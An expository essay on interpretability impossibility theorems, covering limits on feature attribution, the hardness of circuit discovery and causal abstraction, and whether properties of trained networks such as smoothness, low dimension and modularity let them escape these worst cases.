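# How far trained neural networks are from the worst cases in interpretability impossibility results

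## What the impossibility results say and how a trained network could escape them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple operations, and its weights, a long list of numbers, determine what it computes. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, adjusts the weights until the network does well on data.

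Several theorems show that some method of explaining a network must fail, or take too much computation, if the network can be any function its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) can express. Most of these are worst-case results, which concern the hardest member of a class of networks or functions. That member may not resemble a typical one, and trained networks are a small and unusual part of the class. So the theorems don't establish whether the networks people use are among the hard ones or, if they aren't, which of their properties make them easier to explain.

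### Gradient descent

Training starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, and a loss function combines its errors into one number, the loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats with a new gradient. Each step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θ is the list of weights, L is the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, each step usually uses only a small random batch of the data, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

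A trained network is one whose weights come from this process, rather than being random or set by hand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that a researcher can record every weight, gradient and activation (the value a neuron takes on a given input) during training. In their view, the obstacle to understanding is the complex, hard-to-predict way that architecture, data and learning rule interact.

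### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to an output. For a loan model with features such as income and credit score, an applicant might use the attribution scores to decide what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a popular family of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at such questions once the class of possible models is rich enough.

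A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces a chosen behaviour by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the search for circuits are NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so it has no fast algorithm unless P equals NP.

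Causal abstraction is the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm, and investigators test it by intervening on both and comparing the outputs. Suppose a sentence introduces two people and breaks off just before naming the one who receives a gift. A candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. An investigator replaces the activations thought to hold this variable with their values from a different sentence, and checks whether the network answers as the algorithm would after the same swap. This requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under some conditions on the inputs and layers, every algorithm for a task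 fits every network that solves it if the alignment map may be any invertible function. Passing the test with such an unrestricted map therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network runs.

### A count of functions

A network with 10 inputs, each 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. If its one output is also 0 or 1, a function can assign either value to each possible input independently, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, a number with 309 digits.

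Writing out the table takes 1,024 bits. Some functions, such as "copy the first input", have much shorter descriptions, but most do not. Only 2¹⁰⁰⁵ − 1 binary strings have 1,004 bits or fewer, and each can describe at most one function, so fewer than one function in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the table. Fewer than one in 10¹⁵³ has a description half the table's length or less. These limits hold for any description language fixed in advance.

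This is already a crude impossibility result. For almost every function on 10 inputs, any complete and correct explanation must be about as long as the table, whatever method produces it.

Training never samples evenly from that set. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies functions of 7 binary inputs, for which the table has 128 rows. If a learner sees 64 of the rows, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with those rows, and one picked uniformly at random does no better than chance on the other 64. Ordinary networks do much better than chance when the target is simple, so they must be more likely to learn some of these functions than others. Part of this bias exists before training starts, because random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*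 (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, for a given dataset, architecture and optimisation procedure, the trained network represents only a restricted subset of the possible functions.

Theorists still work with the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues justify this by arguing that so little is known about interpretability problems that it makes sense to ask first which of them can be solved without extra assumptions. A hardness proof then shows that some extra assumption is necessary, but not which one.

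### Four candidate properties

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to compute functions with short descriptions more often than they would if all functions were equally likely. For example, "copy the first input" is one of 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions of ten inputs. If random weights produced it once in a thousand draws, it would appear about 2¹⁰¹⁴ times as often as it would if all functions were equally likely.

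Local smoothness is a limit on how fast a network's output, or the slope of that output, can change near a given input. The graphs of f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) are never more than 0.01 apart, but the slope of f is always 1 while the slope of g varies between −9 and 11. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over a whole domain or a stated region. It is 1 for f and 11 for g. Someone who uses the slope of g at a randomly chosen point to predict whether g rises or falls when x increases by 0.5 will be wrong nearly half the time.

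A network's effective dimension is the number of directions, in weights or in activations, that matter for what it does. The function abx has two weights, a and b, but only their product matters. Doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged, so its effective dimension is one. Similarly, a layer of 1,000 neurons has an effective dimension of about five if its activations on all realistic inputs lie close to a five-dimensional plane. Greenspan and colleagues point to directions of very low variance in activation space as a sign that real networks are somewhat like this.

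Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into parts with strong interactions within them and weak interactions between them. In one task that Sutter and colleagues study, a network receives four items and must determine whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". A modular network might use one group of neurons for the first pair, another for the second, and a few more to compare the results, and an investigator could study each group separately. A network in which every neuron mixes all four items could give the same answers.

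A function with a short description may not be smooth, and training may not find it. The parity function, for example, outputs 1 when an odd number of certain chosen inputs are 1. With 10 inputs, 10 bits are enough to specify which ones are chosen, so parity is about as simple as functions get. It is also as jumpy as a function can be, because flipping any one of the chosen inputs always flips the output. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that networks can express parity, but gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently when it has to discover which inputs count.

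### Three ways for a true theorem not to bind

The trained network may violate one of the theorem's assumptions. Bilodeau and colleagues note that no impossibility result can be fully general, because most attribution methods give correct answers on linear models. Their theorem therefore assumes a rich class of models, which contains every behaviour the user wants to tell apart and lets each continue in simple ways on other inputs. The set of all functions a neural architecture can represent easily meets this condition, but the set that training produces may not. Bilodeau and colleagues say their theory does not rule out help from structure in the data or the learning algorithm.

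An escape of this sort requires showing that trained networks break the assumption and then proving that the method works without it. The second step is easy to forget. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined the models axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is a random number. This class is far too limited for their theorem to apply, but for suitable baselines (the reference inputs against which the method compares), the sign of the attribution at x = 1 still disagrees with the true slope in more than a quarter of draws of a.

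Alternatively, the hard cases may exist but rarely occur. Training is an example. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest showing that, even for a network of three threshold units, it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly. Yet engineers routinely train vastly larger networks. Hardness proofs rely on specially built instances, and gradient descent may have no tendency to reach them. Similarly, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that proving good weights exist does not guarantee that training finds them.

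Showing that hard cases are rare requires evidence about their share among the networks that training produces, not among all possible weight settings. That means counting failures across many trained networks or proving a theorem about a distribution that resembles them. Either result would only be a probability, and would offer little protection against somebody who builds a hard case on purpose. Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic about how rare the hard cases are. They observe that existing circuit-finding methods often disagree with one another or return circuits that do not match the network's behaviour, and they read this as a sign that worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on real difficulty. This evidence seems suggestive but not decisive, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem too.

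A weaker question may also be enough. Finding a circuit from which no neuron could be dropped is often hard, but Adolfi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit. Such a circuit may include unnecessary neurons, but it has at least one known neuron whose removal destroys the circuit's behaviour. Similarly, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably detects whether an output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the change in the feature is small enough. Neither result depends on training, so measuring trained networks could not strengthen or weaken it. Relying on either result instead requires an argument that the weaker answer serves the purpose. For example, a quasi-minimal circuit may be enough for someone who wants to know where to break the circuit, but not for someone who wants the shortest description.

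The causal abstraction theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can produce every output, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks roughly meet these conditions. If so, the theorem applies to all of them, and they can't escape it by violating an assumption or because hard cases are rare. The remaining options are to restrict the alignment map or to demand more of it. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but then someone has to justify the assumption that trained networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence of exceptions. Requiring the map to work on inputs it was not fitted to could also help, because the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone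 could learn it from limited data.

### Atypical structure and sufficient structure

Given the count above, trained networks are almost certainly atypical, but this does not imply that their structure is enough for a guarantee. A guarantee is a proved statement that a method gives a correct answer, or a bounded error, on every network that meets stated conditions. To get one, someone must first prove that a structural property implies the bound, and then show that real networks have enough of that property for the bound to be useful.

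Smoothness shows how the second requirement can fail. If a network's slope changes by at most L per unit of input, then the slope at one point predicts the output at distance r with an error of at most Lr²/2. If the output is a probability and r = 1, then L = 0.1 limits the error to 0.05, which is useful. L = 1,000 gives a bound of 500, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Yet the network with L = 1,000 may still be far smoother than most functions its architecture can express.

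A trained network could be simple and still be hard to explain. Suppose that every trained network on 10 binary inputs had a description of 300 bits or fewer. That would exclude nearly all functions but leave room for about 10⁹⁰, any number of which might be hard to explain. The counterexamples that Bilodeau and colleagues construct in their proofs are themselves very simple functions made of linear pieces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts a preference for simpler explanations as a legitimate way to choose between those that fit equally well, but warns that it does not always single one out.

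Nobody has yet closed this gap in general. Greenspan and colleagues present worst-case guarantees as the goal of a research programme. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep learning minimises any precise notion of complexity, because researchers have characterised the bias exactly only in very specific settings.

A convincing explanation of a trained network is not evidence that the network has enough structure to escape the impossibility results. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that saliency maps (attributions drawn over an image) and sparse autoencoders (tools that split activations into many rarely active features) both give plausible results on networks with random weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a proof that the logical AND of every pair of inputs can be read from the activations of suitable random one-layer networks. Finding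 such an AND in a trained network therefore does not show that the network uses it. The finding is much more informative when compared with the same measurement on an untrained copy of the network.

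## Proofs about feature attribution and what smoothness restores

The impossibility proof for feature attribution is short, and functions of one variable are enough to follow it. It concerns methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Write f for the network, x₁, …, xₘ for the features of the input x, and Φⱼ for the score of feature j. The baseline that the scores refer to may be a single input or a distribution of inputs X. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output:

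Φ₁ + … + Φₘ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of one-variable functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ), the score Φⱼ equals the score the method gives when applied to fⱼ alone.

Integrated Gradients, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as the most widely used method of its family, has both properties. It moves in a straight line from a baseline b to x and accumulates the slope along the way:

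Φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

SHAP has them too. It replaces baseline values with actual values one feature at a time and, for each feature, averages the resulting change in output over all orders of replacement.

### The theorem

Suppose someone wants to use the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a verdict, possibly with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of the verdict "rises" over all networks in the class whose output does rise. Its specificity is the lowest probability of the verdict "falls" over all networks whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every complete and linear method, and every test, a rich enough class of networks gives

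specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A perfect test would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A biased coin that lands on "rises" with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which already reaches the limit without using any scores. In this sense, the scores are no better than random guessing. The same bound holds for other pairs of local behaviours, such as "the feature has no effect here" and "it has some effect".

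### The proof

If a network is a sum of one-variable functions fⱼ(xⱼ), then by linearity the score of feature j is the score of fⱼ alone. Because fⱼ has only one variable, completeness fixes this score at fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. The score depends on the value of fⱼ at the input and its average over the baseline, but not on whether fⱼ rises or falls at the input.

It remains to find two functions with opposite local behaviour and the same score. Let the input be 0 and the baseline 3, and consider

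f(t) = t and g(t) = −t + 3 max(0, t − 1).

Within distance 1 of the input, f rises with slope 1 and g falls with slope 1. At t = 1, g turns and rises with slope 2, reaching 3 at the baseline, where f is also 3. Both scores are 0 − 3 = −3. The functions also agree at the input, so knowing their outputs at both points as well as the scores would not help tell them apart.

Any test therefore receives the same score for f and g. If it returns "rises" with probability p on that score, its sensitivity is at most p because of f, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because of g. Their sum is at most 1, which proves the theorem.

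The proof changes little when the baseline is a distribution. If some baseline inputs lie beyond 1, adding c·max(0, t − 1) to a function shifts its average over the baseline by c times a positive number, so some value of c produces whatever average the proof requires. With many features, the same adjustment works one feature at a time.

### What the proof assumes

The richness assumption holds if each local behaviour can continue outside the neighbourhood with two linear pieces. In a network built from the function max(0, t), known as ReLU, a bend like the one in g takes one neuron. The description of g is therefore nearly as short as that of f, so a preference for short descriptions does not exclude the bad cases. To exclude them, training would have to avoid functions that turn between the input and the baseline.

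There is no reason to expect a feature's attribution score to have the same sign as the local slope when the true relationship changes direction. Suppose a network has correctly learned that the number of mistakes people make at work follows (h − 8)², where h is hours of sleep. For someone who sleeps 9 hours, with a baseline of 6, the score is 1 − 4 = −3. Yet the slope at 9 hours is +2, so sleeping slightly longer would increase the mistakes. The score correctly gives the difference from the baseline. It misleads only people who use it to predict the effect of small changes, which is the use the theorem concerns.

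The turn may also lie where there are no data. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features that are always equal in the data. The usual version of SHAP combines the first feature of one input with the second feature of another, so it evaluates the network at points where the two features differ. Changing the function at those points changes the SHAP scores but not the predictions on the data. The training loss depends only on the data, so it does not directly constrain the function at those points. If anything keeps its values there reasonable, it must be the architecture or the training process.

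The other assumptions are about the method. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores a language model's internal components with a method that is neither complete nor linear. The method only compares scores with each other, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, and their sum is arbitrary. The theorem does not apply to such a method, but the scores could still be wrong.

### An average case

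The theorem concerns the worst members of a class, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score at x = 1 is often wrong for the simple family axⁿ − x. This counts against the idea that typical members behave better.

The slope at 1 is na − 1, which is positive when a > 1/n. With a baseline of 0, the score is a − 1, which is positive only when a > 1. The signs disagree for every a between 1/n and 1. If n = 10 and a has a standard normal distribution, that is 30% of draws. The signs disagree more often with other baselines. With n = 4 and standard normal baseline inputs, the score is −2a − 1 and the slope is 4a − 1, so the signs disagree in 71% of draws.

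But anyone who knew that the network belonged to this family could still recover a from the score and then compute the slope exactly. The theorem's bound fails here, as expected for such a small class, and only the usual reading of the sign is wrong. So a restriction on trained networks could make attributions informative without making them safe to read in the usual way. The user would have to know the restriction and work out what the score implies under it.

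### Smoothness and attributions

Bounding the Lipschitz constant alone does not remove the impossibility. If we halve both functions in the proof, no slope exceeds 1, but both scores become −1.5 and the local slopes still have opposite signs.

A limit of β per unit on how fast the slope changes is more useful. By the earlier bound on predicting outputs from slopes, a one-variable function then satisfies

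f(x) − f(b) = f′(x)(x − b) + remainder, with |remainder| ≤ β(x − b)²/2.

The left side is the score, and the first term on the right is the local slope times the distance from the baseline. In the sleep example, β = 2 and the slope term is 2 × 3 = 6. The remainder is −9, the largest size the bound allows, which reverses the sign of the score. With a baseline of 8.5 hours, the slope term is 1, the remainder is −0.25, and the score of 0.75 has the right sign. The score is guaranteed to have the right sign whenever the baseline is within a distance of less than 2|f′(x)|/β from x.

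*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves a version for many features. On smooth enough models, a method that is complete and linear, and that also satisfies a further axiom called sensitivity, gives the same scores as Gradient×Input, which multiplies each feature by its slope, plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear. This guarantee is somewhat limited in use, because where the remainder is small enough for the scores to describe local behaviour reliably, the plain gradient also describes it with less computation.

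Günther and colleagues find a similar dividing line using a different definition of success. They start with all the functions that are possible given what the user already knows, and keep those that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if narrowing this set to functions that also share the explanation makes the set less able to fit random labels. They find that a bound on the slope is not enough to make gradients informative, because a function can still change direction just outside a tiny neighbourhood of the input, so its gradient at the input gives no information about its behaviour elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the slope's rate of change is also bounded. Even without that bound, it is informative if each gradient is published with a radius within which it provably varies slowly.

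For SHAP, the results concern decision trees, which split the inputs by a series of threshold questions. The scores are informative if the trees' depth has a fixed limit, but not if the trees may be arbitrarily deep. Any strict reduction counts as informative, however small, so the negative results are stronger than the positive ones, which don't bound the error of any conclusion that a user might draw.

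Smoothness also makes scores stable, but stable scores can still be wrong. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) splits the change in a modified Integrated Gradients score into two parts. When the input moves a distance η, the part that comes from the network's response is at most (L + βR/2)η, where L bounds the slope, β bounds how fast the slope changes, and R is the distance to the baseline. In the sleep example, going from 9 to 9.1 hours moves the ordinary score only from −3 to −2.79, but both scores have the wrong sign for someone deciding whether to sleep longer.

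### Querying the network directly

Anyone who can run the network can query it on other inputs instead of using the attribution scores. One query slightly to the right of 0 distinguishes the halved functions, although their scores are identical. A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee for this approach, unlike for complete and linear attributions.

Suppose a feature can vary over an interval of length d around its current value, and varying it either never changes the output or changes it by at least e somewhere in the interval. One can test for an effect by drawing n values uniformly at random from the interval, running the network on each, and reporting an effect if any output differs from the original output f(x). This test never reports an effect that is absent, so its specificity is 1.

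For the sensitivity, consider a point where the output differs from f(x) by e. The output changes by at most L per unit, so it still differs from f(x) at every point closer than e/L. These points fill a stretch of length 2e/L, and each query lands in it with probability 2e/(Ld). The chance that all n queries miss gives the guarantee of Bilodeau and colleagues:

sensitivity ≥ 1 − (1 − 2e/(Ld))ⁿ.

For L = 1, d = 0.05 and e = 0.01, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so the probability that at least one of five queries finds the effect is 1 − 0.6⁵, about 92%. The formula assumes that the point of largest change lies at least e/L from the ends of the interval. If the point lies at an end, half of the stretch falls outside the interval, the probability per query drops to 0.2, and the probability for five queries drops to 67%. Twelve queries are enough to raise it above 92%.

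The number of queries needed grows in proportion to L. With L = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, 90% sensitivity takes about 575 queries. Without a limit on L, the stretch could be arbitrarily narrow, and no fixed number of queries would be enough.

The number of features matters far more. In an appendix, Bilodeau and colleagues extend the guarantee to several features that vary together. The stretch becomes a box, and with m features its share of the whole region is (2e/(Ld))ᵐ, if L limits the change in output relative to the largest change in any one feature. For ten features and the same numbers, the share is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. They estimate that this case takes roughly 20,000 queries, and by the formula 90% sensitivity takes about 22,000. With the same smoothness, it would take about 210 million queries for twenty features and about 10⁴⁰ for a hundred.

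*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) finds the same pattern in the size of explanations rather than the number of queries. The complexity of explaining a Lipschitz function grows exponentially with the input dimension, but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

This is why smoothness must be combined with low dimension. Suppose the network has a hundred inputs but its output in this region depends on only three of them. A random query that varies all hundred then hits the relevant box with probability at least 0.4³ = 0.064, because the other 97 make no difference. About 35 queries give 90% sensitivity, even if nobody knows in advance which three inputs matter. Identifying those three takes more queries, but the number needed no longer grows exponentially with the total number of inputs. The proofs don't establish whether trained networks have a small enough L and few enough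 relevant directions, so that has to be measured. They also don't show how often training produces misleading attributions, which Bilodeau and colleagues examine in separate experiments.

### Other limits on attribution

Several related theorems rest on different assumptions, and smoothness does not help equally with all of them.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, study piecewise-linear functions, which include all ReLU networks. They prove that one score per feature cannot, in general, satisfy two properties at once. The first is a looser form of completeness, in which the output can be any fixed function of the scores and the input. The second is that the scores stay constant within a region where the network is a single linear function. The two conflict because a linear function of m variables has m weights and a constant,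 which is one more number than m scores can represent.

A slightly modified, continuous version of their example shows the resulting problem: x₁ + 2 max(0, x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2 max(0, x₂ − 1). Wherever both features exceed 1, the slopes are 3 and 1, so the first feature always matters more locally. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), equal scores of 4 at (2, 2), and 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), so the ranking reverses within one linear region. Srinivas and Fleuret propose also scoring each bias (a constant added inside a neuron). For ReLU networks, this larger set of scores meets both requirements exactly.

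*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves a result that applies to each network separately, so it does not require a rich class of models. The paper shows that eight popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and a common form of SHAP, amount to fitting a linear model to the network around the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. However well a linear model fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any linear model can achieve.

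That distance is zero if the network is linear, and the theorem then imposes no limit. Smoothness also shrinks the distance, because by the same bound some linear function stays within βR²/2 of the network over a region of radius R. The limit therefore weakens gradually as the network becomes smoother or the region smaller.

Smoothness does not avoid the impossibility proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022). The theorem requires scores to vary continuously with the input and always point in a direction in which the user can obtain a good enough outcome. No method can meet both requirements for some continuous functions, including x², which is smooth. Suppose a user can move by up to 2 and wants to raise x² by at least 1. Only moving left works for x below −0.75, only moving right works for x above 0.75, and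 either works in between. A continuous score must therefore pass through zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction although both would work.

The function x² is very smooth, so the obstacle is the shape of the set of inputs that lead to a good outcome. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the inputs in a user's preferred class form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), pointing to the nearest input in that class satisfies both requirements. They acknowledge that only very simple classifiers meet this condition.

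Training itself causes a further problem when features are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such features can reflect each model faithfully, stay the same when the model is retrained, and order every pair, all at once. Their proof assumes that some equally good models rely on the correlated features in opposite orders, which random variation between training runs can produce. In their framework, the ranking flips less than 1% of the time if scores are averaged over at least 25 retrained models, but features with symmetric roles are then tied. (They also wrongly summarise the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated Gradients has both.)

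## Proofs that finding circuits is hard and the structure that would make it easier

The theorems about attribution limit what scores can reveal, no matter how much computation goes into the scores. The obstacle to finding circuits is the amount of computation required. A network has finitely many neurons, so a smallest circuit exists for any behaviour, and trying every subset of neurons would find it. But a network of only 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the search is practical only if some method can skip nearly all of them.

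Adolfi and colleagues study this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer feeds the next. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons.

### Sufficient and minimal circuits

A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when every other neuron is set to zero. Some researchers criticise zero as arbitrary, and other definitions use average values or values from another input. A local circuit has to match the network only on a known, finite set of inputs, while a global circuit has to match it on every possible input. The whole network is itself a sufficient circuit, so a useful search has to look for a small one.

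Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to separate several meanings of "small". It has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The operation ⊕, or XOR, gives 1 if exactly one of its two sides is 1. The network outputs v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ … ⊕ v₆. Equal components cancel in pairs, which leaves x₂.

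The smallest global circuit is {v₁}. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also works, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. It is minimal because it contains no smaller sufficient circuit. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal but not minimal, because it contains {v₁}. Quasi-minimality, the weak property from the first section, requires only one known component whose removal breaks the circuit. Even the whole toy network is quasi-minimal, because it fails without v₁.

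Local circuits can be smaller still, or different. The circuit {v₄} matches the network's output of 1 on the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, but on x₁ = x₂ = 1 it outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this difference between local and global circuits helps explain why some circuits look faithful in experiments and then fail elsewhere.

### A hardness proof in miniature

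The basic problem is to decide, given a network, an input and a number u, whether the network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for that input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in this case by running the circuit and comparing its output with the network's.

When the circuit must work on all inputs, the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂, which most researchers believe is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit means looking for an input on which it fails, and a network with 100 binary input variables has about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

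These proofs use a reduction, a quick way to translate every instance of a problem known to be hard into an instance of the new one. A simple reduction to circuit search starts from vertex cover. This is the NP-complete problem of deciding, given a map of towns and roads, whether some set of k towns includes at least one end of every road.

A map translates into a network of neurons that output 1 when their inputs add up to at least some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The network has one input neuron, which receives the value 1, and one neuron per town, which copies it. Each road has a neuron that outputs 1 if at least one of the neurons for its two towns does. The output neuron outputs 1 only if every road neuron does.

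The whole network outputs 1. A sufficient circuit must keep the input neuron, the output neuron, all the road neurons, and enough town neurons to cover every road. With r roads, a sufficient circuit of at most r + 2 + k neurons exists exactly when k towns can cover every road. A fast algorithm for finding small circuits would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly, which would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP.

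This network has only two hidden layers, and all its connections have weight 1, so shallow depth and small weights do not make the search easy. The network also computes a very simple function, copying an input of 0 or 1 to its output. Its activations vary along a single direction because all the neurons switch on or off together. Simplicity bias and low effective dimension in the activations therefore cannot remove the hardness by themselves. The hardness comes from the wiring, so any guarantee that the search is easy must restrict the wiring too.

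Modularity is more promising in this example. If the towns form small clusters with few roads between them, we can solve each cluster separately for each choice of which towns to pick at the ends of the connecting roads. When the roads form a tree, vertex cover is easy for maps of any size.

The reduction relies on hand-set weights that encode a difficult map, and it does not show how often training produces such weights. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some benevolent structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far speaks against it. Part of that evidence is that existing circuit-finding methods disagree, but this could be because a network can have several minimal circuits. The toy XOR network has five: {v₁}, {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}. Two methods could return different ones and both be right. This would not explain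 the circuits that fail to match the network at all, which seem to be the better evidence.

### Small parameters and approximate answers

NP-hardness would matter less if the running time grew quickly only with some quantity that stays small in practice. One example is vertex cover, which asks whether choosing at most k towns on a map can put a chosen town at an end of every road. If a road has no chosen town yet, a solution must include one of its two ends, so the search splits in two, and it can do this at most k times in a row. The running time is about 2ᵏ times a polynomial in the size of the map, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k.

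Clique, which asks whether some k of n points are all joined to one another, seems different. The obvious method tries every group of k points. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups, whereas 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for Clique, and most researchers believe Clique has none.

Adolfi and colleagues consider parameters of both the network and the requested circuit, including depth, width, the number of input and output neurons, and the largest weight. They find that the search for a bounded sufficient circuit stays W[1]-hard even when depth and other such parameters are small. These parameters all measure size rather than how modular the wiring is, so the results leave open whether the search would be easier in more modular networks.

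Even finding an approximate answer is hard for many kinds of circuit. For these, Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best possible answer. They also rule out polynomial-time schemes that come within any chosen percentage of it.

Another of their results rules out algorithms that are always fast and give a wrong answer in only a small number of cases. This is compatible with hard networks being extremely rare, because "small" refers to the number of errors rather than their share of all cases. Results of this type exclude error counts that grow only polynomially with the size of the instance, while the number of possible instances grows exponentially. For example, an algorithm that failed on 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks that 1,000 bits can describe would be wrong on only one network in 2⁵⁰⁰.

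### Finding a quasi-minimal circuit

The efficient algorithm for quasi-minimal circuits is a binary search. It takes the neurons in any order and searches the sequence of circuits formed by adding them one at a time to the empty circuit. If the empty circuit fails and the whole network succeeds, at least one addition must turn a failing circuit into a working one, and the neuron added at that step is a breaking point.

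A binary search can find such a place by testing the circuit halfway along, then continuing in the first half if the circuit works and in the second if it fails. Each test halves what remains, so a network with a million neurons takes about 20 tests. For a local circuit on one input, each test takes only one run of the circuit.

The guarantee does little to limit the size of the set found. In the toy network, the order v₁, v₂, …, v₆ gives {v₁} after two tests, while the reverse order gives all six components after three. Both answers correctly identify v₁ as a breaking point.

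### Greedy removal and monotonicity

Many circuit-finding methods work by greedy removal. They start with the whole network, remove each component in turn, and restore it if the remaining circuit no longer matches the network. With n components, one pass takes n tests. A more thorough version repeats the pass until no single removal works, which can take on the order of n² tests. Hadad and colleagues prove that this version always ends at a locally minimal circuit.

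In the toy network, such a circuit can be five times as large as necessary. Greedy removal can drop only v₆ from the whole network. Without v₂, for example, the remaining components give x₁ ⊕ x₂, and without v₄ they give x₁. Once v₆ is gone, removing any one of the other five still changes the function computed. Greedy removal therefore stops at {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} whatever order it tries the components in, and repeating the pass changes nothing. To get further, it would have to remove two components at once, such as v₂ and v₃.

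Hadad and colleagues trace the stronger guarantees to a property they call circuit monotonicity. A network and a definition of faithfulness have this property if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks it because {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not.

If adding components to a faithful circuit keeps it faithful (monotonicity), one pass of greedy removal always ends at a minimal circuit. Suppose the pass ends at C, and take any smaller circuit inside C. The smaller circuit lacks some component i of C. The algorithm kept i because removing it left an unfaithful circuit, and that circuit contained all of the smaller one. By monotonicity, the smaller circuit is also unfaithful.

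A minimal circuit may still be far from the smallest. For example, a central town with roads to ten outer towns gives a network of 23 neurons. If greedy removal starts with the central town, it can remove it, because the outer towns cover all the roads. It then has to keep all ten outer towns and ends with 22 neurons, while keeping only the central town would have left 13. These road networks are monotone, because all their connections are positive and switching on one more neuron cannot switch another off. Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard even for them, so a proof that trained networks are monotone would not make the problem easy in general.

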